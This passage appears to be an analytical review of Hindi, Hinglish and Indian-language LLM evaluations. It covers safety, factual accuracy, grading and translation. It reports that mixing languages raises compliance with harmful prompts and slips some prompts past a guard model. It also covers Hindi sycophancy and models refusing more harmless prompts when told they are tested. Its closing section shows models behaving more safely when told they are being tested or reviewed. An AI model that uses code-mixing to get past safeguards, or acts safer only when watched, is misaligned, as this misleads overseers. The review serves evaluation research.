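On the local test, mixing raised Phi's compliance from 36.63% to 68.73%, but added only about 10 points for Llama and Mistral. Those two models already complied with about three-quarters of the local prompts in English, which left less room for an increase, so the smaller rise doesn't show that they handled mixing better. Mixing reduced the number of safe answers by about half for Phi, 41% for Mistral and 37% for Llama, compared with English.

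Llama's compliance depended more on the subject of the prompt than on the language. In English, it was 47 points higher on the local prompts than on the general ones, while mixing Hindi and English added 21 points on the general prompts and 9 on the local ones. The two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, but a developer who fixed only the handling of Hinglish would still have a model that complied with most harmful requests about caste.

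The local test has only about 30 prompts per language, and Hindi probably has fewer. All three English rates for Hindi are multiples of 5%, which fits 20 prompts but not 30, since 45% of 30 is 13.5. If there were 20, Llama's increase in Hindi would be two or three prompts. The study also didn't test the same prompts in plain Hindi, so the increase could come from using Hindi rather than from mixing it with English.

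### Which words influence the answer

To explain the extra harm, Banerjee and colleagues estimated how strongly each word in a prompt influences the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their example, the English word "destruction" scored 0.92 and the model declined to answer. In a mixed-language prompt, the Hindi counterpart "nuksan" scored 0.33 and the model gave a prejudiced answer. They conclude that mixing languages makes the model give too little weight to words that signal harm.

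The evidence doesn't establish this. A word's score measures its influence on the answer the model gave, so the scores should change whenever a refusal becomes a harmful answer, whatever the cause. Scores stayed stable when both versions got harmful answers or both got safe ones, which fits this simpler explanation equally well. The prompts in the example also don't appear to be exact translations, since one asks about waste and the other about defacing historical sites.

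A further experiment counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the model misses harmful words because they are no longer in English. The researchers translated only some of the words in English prompts and asked Mistral for a mixed-language answer. If that explanation were right, translating the harmful words should have increased compliance the most. But with only the most toxic word in Bengali, compliance was 28%, compared with 20% for fully English prompts and 64% for fully mixed ones. When less toxic words were translated instead, compliance averaged about 64% across the ten languages, close to the 72% for full mixing.

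Banerjee and colleagues take this to mean that the words around the toxic ones matter more for recognising harm. That is plausible, though the request for a mixed-language answer may also have weakened refusals. This analysis used only the general prompts, so it cannot explain why the models complied with so many local prompts in plain English.

### Why a filter for image prompts gives a much smaller figure

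*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that looks tiny by comparison. Students in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states red-teamed image generators by trying to make them produce harmful pictures. The researchers took the prompts that mixed languages, translated the non-English parts into English and ran both versions through Google's guard model, ShieldGemma. It rated only 2.13% of the prompts unsafe in English but safe in mixed language.

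That percentage is a share of all the mixed-language prompts, most of which ShieldGemma labelled safe in either form. The organisers had encouraged students to write prompts that look harmless as text but lead to harmful pictures. Out of 10,000 such prompts, ShieldGemma would flag 546 in English and miss 213 of those in mixed language:

213 / 546 ≈ 39%

Banerjee and colleagues used only harmful prompts, so the 39% is a closer comparison than the 2.13%. But they counted harmful answers from a language model, while this comparison is based on the labels a filter gives to prompts, so it doesn't show whether the image generators produced more harmful pictures from the mixed versions.

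Mixing also made the filter stricter in some cases. Another 1.57% of prompts changed from safe in English to unsafe in mixed language, so the share flagged fell only from 5.46% to 4.90%. With Perspective, the toxicity classifier, 5.27% changed in one direction and 4.97% in the other. In one of Rastogi and colleagues' examples, a prompt about a man holding a rope was labelled unsafe with the Hausa word for rope and safe with the English one. Many of the changes may therefore reflect unstable labels more than a consistent weakness to mixed language. The figures cover several African and Indian languages together, with no separate result for Hinglish.

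### Factual questions in Hinglish

Strong models lose only a little accuracy on factual questions in Hinglish. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, used GPT-5.2 to rewrite difficult closed-book questions in 12 languages, each mixed with English. They produced the Hindi-English versions in both scripts. A language model graded the answers.

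| Model | English | Hinglish in Devanagari | Hinglish in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.8 | 18.6 |

The script made little difference for most models, unlike in the health messages, though both versions of GPT-OSS did worse in Latin letters. The difference may be small for most models because GPT-5.2 also converted these questions into Latin letters, and its spelling is probably much tidier than that of a person typing on a phone.

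Winata and colleagues did not include plain Hindi, so their results can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of Hindi. IndicKLAR, a test from Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, could separate the two effects because it covers the same facts in English, in Indian languages and in mixtures of English and Indian languages.

Singh's study from September 2026 does include all three, with very different results. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The set has 1,190 questions in English, 2,242 in Hindi and 2,242 in Hinglish. Three models answered all 5,674 questions, giving 17,022 answers. The table shows the share of answers counted as errors.

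| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 96.7% | 94.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | over 99% | over 99% |

The models did about equally badly in Hindi and Hinglish, so mixing in English made almost no difference. The measured error rates in both are probably far higher than the true rates, because the word-overlap grading can count correct answers as errors, especially answers in English.

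The Hinglish is also unlike what people type. Singh used a dictionary to replace up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words in each Hindi text with English ones, and left the rest in Devanagari. Singh had tried to get access to natural Hinglish questions but could not.

### A signal of error inside the model

Singh mainly wanted to know whether the models' hidden states indicate that an answer is wrong. To test this, Singh trained probes, simple classifiers that take hidden states as input. The probes worked much like the scores along a refusal direction, but they predicted errors instead of harm. Singh applied them just before the model began its answer and at the answer's last token.

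The study measures their success with AUROC, another name for the AUC used in the tests of harmful prompts. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two right ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is

3 / 4 = 0.75

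The table shows the AUROC on Hinglish answers for probes trained only on English or only on Hindi.

| Model | Before the answer: English-trained | Hindi-trained | End of the answer: English-trained | Hindi-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These scores are high, and little or no lower than those of probes trained on Hinglish itself. Singh attributes the better results of the Hindi-trained probes to the grammar and script that Hindi shares with this kind of Hinglish. But every Hinglish question is an altered version of a Hindi question from the training set, so a probe could have learned which questions the model gets wrong and recognised them in their altered form. This might also explain why some Hindi-trained probes did better on Hinglish than probes trained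 on it.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. For Mistral, the best Hindi-trained probe applied before the answer used layer 2, where the model has done very little processing. It may have picked up something simple, such as the type of question or the length of the passage. If the grading counted English answers as errors, a probe could also score well by predicting the language of the answer. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 answers in Hindi were right, so its probe scores are especially uncertain.

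If the signal is genuine, a model could still give the wrong answer for different reasons. Its hidden state may indicate only that the passage is hard to process, which would predict an error without supplying the right answer. In other cases the model may have the right answer and lose it later, as Wang and colleagues found when Llama 2 switched from English to the language of the question. Singh's probes can't distinguish between these cases, because they predict only whether an answer will be right or wrong.

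A signal that a probe can read also may not affect what the model writes. Singh told the model to give only a short, direct answer, so it had little reason to abstain. For the signal to affect the output, the model would need training that links it to saying "I don't know", or a separate detector would need to withhold suspect answers.

A detector could help, but at a cost. Suppose it caught 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly flagged 10% of right ones. By Singh's grading, 1,000 Hinglish answers from Llama would include 756 wrong ones. The detector would let through about 76 wrong answers and 220 right ones, so the share of wrong answers among those that users see would fall from 76% to

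76 / (76 + 220) ≈ 26%

It would also withhold about 700 of the 1,000 answers. If the grading overstates the errors, many of those would have been correct.

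## How translation, word forms and automatic grading affect the results

Most tests in Hindi use prompts that people or software have translated from English, and a program or a language model then grades the answers. Errors at either step can produce a false gap between languages or hide a real one.

### Translated and locally written prompts

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 tests published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of which measure safety. Native speakers wrote all the material for 8 of the 37. Two were translated entirely from English, two contained only machine-generated text, and the other 25 mixed these methods. This classification is rough, because agreement on how much of the data was native was low (kappa of 0.21) when the second author rescored 12 of the tests. Low-resource languages were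 the main focus of 7 of the 27 safety tests and 9 of the 10 tests of general ability.

Machine translation can introduce many errors. LinguaSafe, one of the tests in the review, used a language model to rework each machine translation and people to refine the result. This cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. In work on another test, ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes changed unsafe answers as it translated them, which could make the translated test milder than the original.

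Even an accurate translation covers only the harms in the English original. One dataset in the review replaced American social security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but kept Western categories of harm. IndoSafety, an Indonesian test, added seven local categories, such as regional separatism. In its tests, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese. If the same is true of Hindi, tests in textbook Hindi will overstate how safe models are for people who write informally.

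Mustafa and Wu conclude that natively written tests consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss. However, they classify both works they cite for this, LinguaSafe and IndoSafety, as mixed. They also cite a Chinese test built around local values, whose prompts succeeded against ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese tests. But the local-values test also used trickier prompts, so local content may not explain the difference. A fairer comparison would give the same model a literal translation and a locally adapted version of the same prompt.

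### The Beacon test in Hindi

In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) made this comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each item in the Beacon test contains a user's claim, a question and two answers, and the model must choose between them. One answer is accurate or principled, and the other agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Sattigeri used 50 items in English and in culturally adapted Hindi. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a model designed mainly for programming, also answered a literal Hindi translation. It chose the sycophantic answer for none of the items in English, 1 in literal Hindi (2%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 6%) and 8 in adapted Hindi (16%, interval 6% to 26%). The difference between the two Hindi versions is 14 percentage points, with an interval of 4 to 26 points.

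The paper gives the English interval as 0% to 0%, which is too narrow. Its method resamples the 50 observed answers, which were all zeros, so it can only produce zeros. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about 3/50, or 6%.

Three other models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, chose the sycophantic answer 4% to 8% of the time in English and 16% to 21.7% of the time in adapted Hindi. They did not answer the literal Hindi version, so their results don't show how much of the increase came from the language and how much from the adaptation. The 21.7% reported for Llama 3 8B is impossible with 50 items, and the paper's breakdown by question type implies 10 sycophantic answers, or 20%.

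Another column in the results, "agreement", is supposed to show how clearly human annotators could identify the better answer. In every row it equals 100% minus the model's sycophancy rate, so it probably doesn't measure human agreement.

It is also doubtful that the adaptation was cultural. In several published examples, the only change is from "mujhe lagta hai" ("I think") to the more formal "mera maanna hai" ("I believe"). Sattigeri's notes describe the new wording as more deferential in one example and more confident in another. A model might simply agree more often with a user who sounds sure. Making the same change in the English prompts would test this.

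Some items are also flawed. In one, the user thinks India has 28 states, and both possible answers agree. In another, the answer marked as accurate gives hockey as India's national sport, although India has never officially declared one. The study is a useful warning that a small change in wording can matter more than a change of language, but provides little evidence about culture.

### What translated exams measure

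Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that translated exams have a different problem because they mostly measure reasoning and factual knowledge. They compared three large open models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B), each in a version that reasons before answering and one that does not.

They ranked the six versions by their scores on a translated maths competition and again on an English one. To compare two rankings, they used Spearman's correlation:

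ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. With six models, the formula becomes 1 − Σd²/35. The result of 0.94 means Σd² was 2, so the two rankings were identical except that two neighbouring models swapped places.

The models' ranking on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge written in each local language, correlated at 0.83 with their ranking on an English knowledge test. Rankings on INCLUDE and the multilingual maths test did not match the votes of users who compared models' answers in seven languages (correlations of −0.26 and −0.09, respectively). These figures come from only six versions of three models, so adding a few more could change them a lot.

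The models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. In an analysis of one Qwen3 version's errors on INCLUDE, more than 96% of the Bengali errors came from wrong facts rather than misread questions.

This is a good reason not to use a translated maths test to choose a model for Hindi speakers. It is a weaker objection to comparing one model's scores on the same questions in Hindi and English, as Anthropic does with Global-MMLU. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability are the same in both cases, so a lower Hindi score must come from the language, the translation or the grading. But a model can read a Hindi question, reason in English and choose an option without writing any Hindi, so a high score is weak evidence that its Hindi answers are good.

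Skorobogat and colleagues propose testing models with round-trip translation instead. A model translates an English text through several languages and back into English, and a judge compares the result with the original. One of their chains runs through Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi. Gemini 3 Flash preserved the meaning well enough to pass on 95.5% of the texts, Gemma 4 31B on 90% and Qwen3 30B on 5%.

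The test does require models to write in each language, but it can't show which language caused a failure. Gemma 3 27B passed on 50% of the texts in this chain. If all five translation steps were equally reliable, each would succeed

0.5^(1/5) ≈ 87%

of the time. But Hindi could also have been nearly perfect and Punjabi much worse. The round-trip scores matched users' votes closely (0.94), but those votes did not include Hindi either.

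### Tokens per word

Models read and write tokens, and the number of tokens per word varies between languages:

tokens per word = number of tokens / number of words

The vocabulary of a tokeniser trained mostly on English contains many whole English words but fewer Hindi ones, so the tokeniser splits other Hindi words into fragments. In the worst case, it splits them into single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A basic English letter takes one byte, while a Devanagari character takes three.

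Text that takes more tokens is slower and more expensive to process, and the extra tokens can also distort a safety test. If a tokeniser uses 1.3 tokens per word in English and 4 in Kannada, a 200-token limit like the one in IndicSafe would cut off answers after about 154 words in English but only 50 in Kannada.

Garg and colleagues set a separate length limit for each model and language to avoid this. Even so, Qwen2.5 72B reached the limit in 12.2% of its answers to harmful prompts in Tamil, 20.0% in Telugu and 21.6% in Kannada, compared with 0.5% in Hindi and none in English. The judge graded these answers in their cut-off form. A cut-off can remove the harmful part of an answer or a late refusal, so it could bias the result either way.

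Poor tokenisation may also make a model less accurate. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu and found lower accuracy where the tokeniser produced more tokens per byte. Tokens per byte understates the difference in tokens per word, because Hindi words have many more bytes than English ones. The finding is a correlation, and limited training text could also explain the lower accuracy, since languages that tokenisers handle badly usually have less of it.

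### Correct answers in the wrong form

Many graders compare an answer with a reference answer. This is harder in a morphologically rich language, where one word takes many forms. The table shows how three common methods would grade correct answers in Hindi and Tamil. Exact matching requires the two texts to be identical, substring matching requires the answer to contain the reference, and F1 measures how many whole words the two texts share.

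| Question | Reference | Correct answer | Exact match | Substring | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Red Fort? | दिल्ली (Dilli) | दिल्ली में (Dilli mein, "in Delhi") | Fail | Pass | 0.67 |
| Where is the Taj Mahal? | आगरा (Agra) | आगरे में (Agre mein, "in Agra") | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Where is Marina Beach? | சென்னை (Chennai) | சென்னையில் (Chennaiyil, "in Chennai") | Fail | Pass | 0 |
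| Which state is Chennai in? | தமிழ்நாடு (Tamil Nadu) | தமிழ்நாட்டில் (Tamil Nattil, "in Tamil Nadu") | Fail | Fail | 0 |

In Hindi, "in" is a separate word, so an answer often keeps the reference word intact, but some nouns ending in -a, such as Agra, can change to -e before it. Tamil attaches "in" to the end of the noun, so the whole word no longer matches the reference, and some nouns also change before the ending. The same grading rule can therefore mark correct answers wrong more often in Tamil than in Hindi, and more often in Hindi than in English.

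*BHASA* (2023), which covers South-East Asian languages, found that GPT-4 sometimes lost credit because a noun in its answer had a different ending from the one in the reference answer. *HeQ* (2025) describes a similar problem in Hebrew, which joins words that English would separate, so one extra letter can make an answer fail.

*BHASA* suggests lemmatisation, which reduces each word to its dictionary form before comparing. That would turn "Agre" back into "Agra", but it could also hide real errors, because the ending sometimes changes the meaning. In Slovak, for example, "trinásť" means 13 and "trináste" means 13th. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) counts wrong word forms separately. In its negation tests in Finnish, Slovak and Russian, they made up between 3% and 52% of the errors made by one of Google's PaLM models. A single accuracy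 score would not show whether a model had misunderstood the question or chosen the wrong ending.

### Word forms or too little text

Complex word forms might also make a language harder for models to learn, but this effect is difficult to separate from that of the amount of training text. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) reanalysed results for a model trained on 50 languages, comparing agglutinative languages, which add a chain of endings to a word, with fusional ones, in which one ending often carries several meanings. Turkish, Tamil and Telugu are agglutinative, and Hindi is mostly fusional. The model predicted text less well in agglutinative languages, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of training tokens.

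But the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text. If a tokeniser needs twice as many tokens per word in Tamil as in Hindi, a million tokens contain half as many words in Tamil. The paper's later analysis attributes most of the gap to such differences in the actual amount of text rather than to word structure itself.

Results for Indian languages also don't clearly show that word structure matters most. In Shukla and colleagues' safety test, models gave harmful answers about equally often in Gujarati, which is related to Hindi, and Kannada, which is agglutinative. No study of Indian languages appears to measure the effect of word forms on refusals or factual accuracy while holding the amount of training text constant. A poor result in Tamil or Telugu could therefore come from scarce text, poor tokenisation, unfair grading or a mixture of these.

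### The same answers under two kinds of grading

IndicQuest v2, published in August 2026, shows how much the grading method can matter even in English. It has 3,471 questions about India, translated from English into 19 Indian languages, with expected answers of one to five words. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* reports six models' results on the English version. Gemma 3 12B graded the answers as the LLM judge, and a program separately checked whether each answer contained the exact reference text.

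| Model | LLM judge | Exact text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 60.1% | 37.8% |
| Sarvam-30B | 48.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4% | 18.2% |

Every model scored 17 to 25 points lower with exact matching than with the judge, and Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Mini swapped places. The judge accepted 72 more answers from Gemma than from GPT, but exact matching accepted 15 fewer. Those two models are too close to rank, but both methods put the other four in the same order. Exact matching is therefore more reliable for ranking models whose scores are far apart than for estimating how many questions a model answers correctly.

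Spelling explains much of the difference between the grading methods. Exact matching can reject a correct answer that is spelled differently, such as "Vagh Nakh" for the weapon "Waghnakh". Under exact matching, Gemini's score fell by only 4 points in law, where many answers are dates, but by 32 in culture, where many are Indian words in Latin letters. Spelling variants could cause similar losses in Indian scripts, but the team did not try exact matching on answers in those scripts.

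Two of the models also answered the questions in nine Indian languages. According to the judge, Gemma 4 got 66.9% right in Hindi, more than in English, while Sarvam-30B got 38.6%, about 10 points less than in English. If the judge were simply more lenient in Hindi, both scores would have risen. Still, the team did not compare the judge with human graders in any language, and GPT-5.4 Mini did the translation, so Gemma's higher Hindi score may not mean that it knows more in Hindi.

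Gemma's results in Assamese, Tamil, Telugu, Odia, Sanskrit and Bengali look unreliable. Its Assamese score is between 4.7 and 5.8 points above its Tamil score in all nine subjects. The gap between separately measured scores should vary far more, as it does between Hindi and Gujarati, where it ranges from 0.7 to 19.2 points. Some scores are also impossible because they don't match any whole number of correct answers. Commercial studies has 153 questions, so 107 correct answers would be 69.9% and 108 would be 70.6%, but the paper gives 70.1% for Assamese. The other four languages have the same problems. Gemma's scores in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Marathi do match whole numbers of correct answers.

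### How a weak grader can make Hindi look safer

Every grader misses some harmful answers and raises some false alarms. The harmful rate that a study reports is therefore

measured rate = true rate × share caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 13% in Hindi. The grader catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Hindi, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in both. The measured rates are

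English: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9%

Hindi: 0.13 × 0.60 + 0.87 × 0.01 ≈ 8.7%

The model now looks safer in Hindi than in English, although it is more harmful in Hindi. If the grader also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless Hindi answers, the measured rate would rise to 12.2%. That is close to the true 13%, but only because the wrongly flagged answers would nearly offset the harmful ones the grader missed. The grader would still be mislabelling many individual answers.

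Catching only 60% is a plausible assumption because the judge in the institutes' joint exercise caught about half of one model's unacceptable answers in Japanese. Guard models can do far worse. Mustafa and Wu describe a Singaporean test in which WildGuard, a guard model built for English, had an F1 score of 78.9% on Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole) and 2.3% on Tamil. If everything it flagged in Tamil was harmful, it caught about 1% of the harmful text. A team that used it to grade answers in Tamil would conclude that almost every model was safe.

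Automatic filters can also make the opposite mistake. In another study in the review, filters that block text a model predicts poorly stopped 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali. The model was weak in Bengali, so it predicted even ordinary questions poorly, and the filters treated most of them as attacks.

LLM judges are also uneven across languages, though less extremely. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a Qwen2.5 7B judge was fooled by answers padded with redundant text 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. A model trained on that judge's preferences could learn to write longer Hindi answers that are no better. When the order of two Swahili answers was swapped, the judge gave the same verdict only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of harmful requests in African languages, found that judges and people agreed 80% of the time in Swahili but less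 than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that checked their judge only in English or reported a single agreement figure for several languages. It also cites work in which a Hindi safety test was harder for judges to grade than an English one.

A second LLM judge can miss the first one's errors. Garg and colleagues compared their main judge, Gemma 4 31B, with GPT-6 Luna and with native speakers. In Telugu, the two judges agreed on 93.9% of labels, about as often as in other languages. But a native speaker accepted only 78.8% of the main judge's Telugu labels, compared with 95.6% in Hindi. In all 68 rejected cases, the main judge had labelled an answer a refusal and the native speaker considered it compliant, so the judge made the tested models look more cautious in Telugu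 than they were.

Four prompts accounted for 46 of those 68 errors. Each prompt appeared 20 times in the sample, so without these four the error rate falls from 21% to

22 / 240 ≈ 9%

This is still higher than the 4.4% in Hindi. However, only one person checked each language, and that person could see the judge's label, so the true error rates may differ.

### Recognising false statements in Hindi

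Graders of factual accuracy can be weaker in Hindi too. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert one error into each of a set of correct answers and summaries in English, Hindi, Arabic and Turkish. Each error was a wrong name, a wrong relation between things (such as the order of two events) or an entirely invented statement. They then gave fourteen models the original and altered versions together and asked them to name the type of error.

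All 14 models did worst in Hindi. GPT-4o identified the right type in 88.6% of English answers and 81.2% of Hindi ones. For summaries, it did so in 80.2% of English ones and 71.6% of Hindi ones. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models, scored 65.5% on English answers and 56.7% on Hindi ones.

Every altered text contained an error, and the model could compare it with the original, so this test does not measure whether a model would detect an error on its own. A model could also detect the error but choose the wrong label. The results suggest that models are worse at analysing errors in Hindi, but do not give the "share caught" in the formula for measured rates.

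The test itself may explain part of the gap. On answers, all 14 models scored between 7.0 and 8.8 points lower in Hindi than in English, even though they vary widely in size and ability. If weak Hindi were the only cause, the gap would probably vary more. Abdaljalil and colleagues also found that planting errors, especially wrong relations, often broke the grammar in Hindi and Turkish, and they later discarded those examples. Annotators who labelled the full set agreed less often in Hindi (a kappa of 0.74) than in English (0.83). If the remaining labels are also less reliable in Hindi, they would lower every model's Hindi score by a similar amount.

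Other detectors, like Singh's probes, read the internal states of the model that gives the answer. The January 2026 study of hallucination detectors asked two Llama and two Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for simple facts such as the capital of a county or region. It then trained such a detector for each model.

On the questions about capitals, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 32% in Hindi. Marking and translation errors could explain some of this drop. The automatic grader was right in more than 95% of the English cases checked but just over 88% of those in other languages, and 12% of the sampled Hindi translations contained errors. But even if every marking error were a correct answer marked wrong, Hindi accuracy would rise only to about 44%.

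The detectors held up better. Those trained and tested in the same language had an average AUROC, multiplied by 100, of 79 in English and about 71 in Hindi. The researchers describe this as a fall of 10%, compared with 58% for accuracy. The comparison flatters the detectors, because a useless one would still score 50. Measured from that point, they lost

(79 − 71) / (79 − 50) ≈ 28%

of their advantage over guessing. This is still about half the relative loss in accuracy.

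Detectors trained only on English did much worse. One type scored 80 to 84 on the three kinds of factual question in English but only about 54 to 60 in Hindi, which is little better than guessing. Adding Hindi and the other languages to the training data recovered most of the loss. A developer can't assume that an error detector trained only on English will work in Hindi.

These results also cast doubt on Singh's finding that detectors trained in English worked well on Hinglish written in Devanagari. The tasks differ, because Singh's models answered from a supplied passage, but the results make it more plausible that those detectors responded to something simpler than errors.

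### When a model knows it is being tested

Even a perfect grader cannot correct for a model that behaves differently during tests. In October 2026, Garg and colleagues published the effects of their safety-test note in all five Indian languages. The table shows refusal rates averaged across their four models.

| Language | Harmful refused: no note | Test note | Harmless refused: no note | Test note |
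|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.8% | 88.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Hindi | 78.9% | 90.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Bengali | 76.3% | 92.0% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Tamil | 70.0% | 85.8% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| Telugu | 74.9% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 10.9% |
| Kannada | 75.1% | 91.2% | 9.7% | 16.5% |

Without the note, the models refused harmful prompts less often in the Indian languages than in English, by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The note removed that gap, and they refused 1.1 points more often in the Indian languages. Prompts that are obviously part of a safety test could therefore hide a gap that exists in ordinary use.

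The note also made the models refuse more harmless prompts, particularly outside English. In the Indian languages, the average refusal rate for these prompts rose from 6.9% to 11.3%, while in English it rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Part of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from general caution. This was clearest in Sarvam-M, whose odds of refusing harmless prompts rose almost as much as its odds of refusing harmful ones.

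The researchers also tried less explicit notes, which had smaller effects. Across all six languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 2.5 points when the note mentioned only that the company logged answers to improve its service, and by 7.1 points when it also mentioned that a safety team would review those answers. Neither note mentioned a test. The prospect of review may therefore make a model more careful, whether or not it treats the prompt as a test.

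In all these cases the researchers told the models about the test or the monitoring, so the results do not show how often a model recognises a test by itself. That matters for the size of the bias. Suppose that a model recognised 30% of harmful prompts in Indian languages as tests, and that its refusals rose on those prompts as much as they did with the explicit note. Its measured refusal rate would then be too high by

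0.30 × 14.4 ≈ 4 points

Garg and colleagues also turned off written reasoning in the two models that offer it. Models that reason before answering may have more opportunity to recognize a prompt as a test, but it is still unknown whether they do so as often in Hindi as in English.
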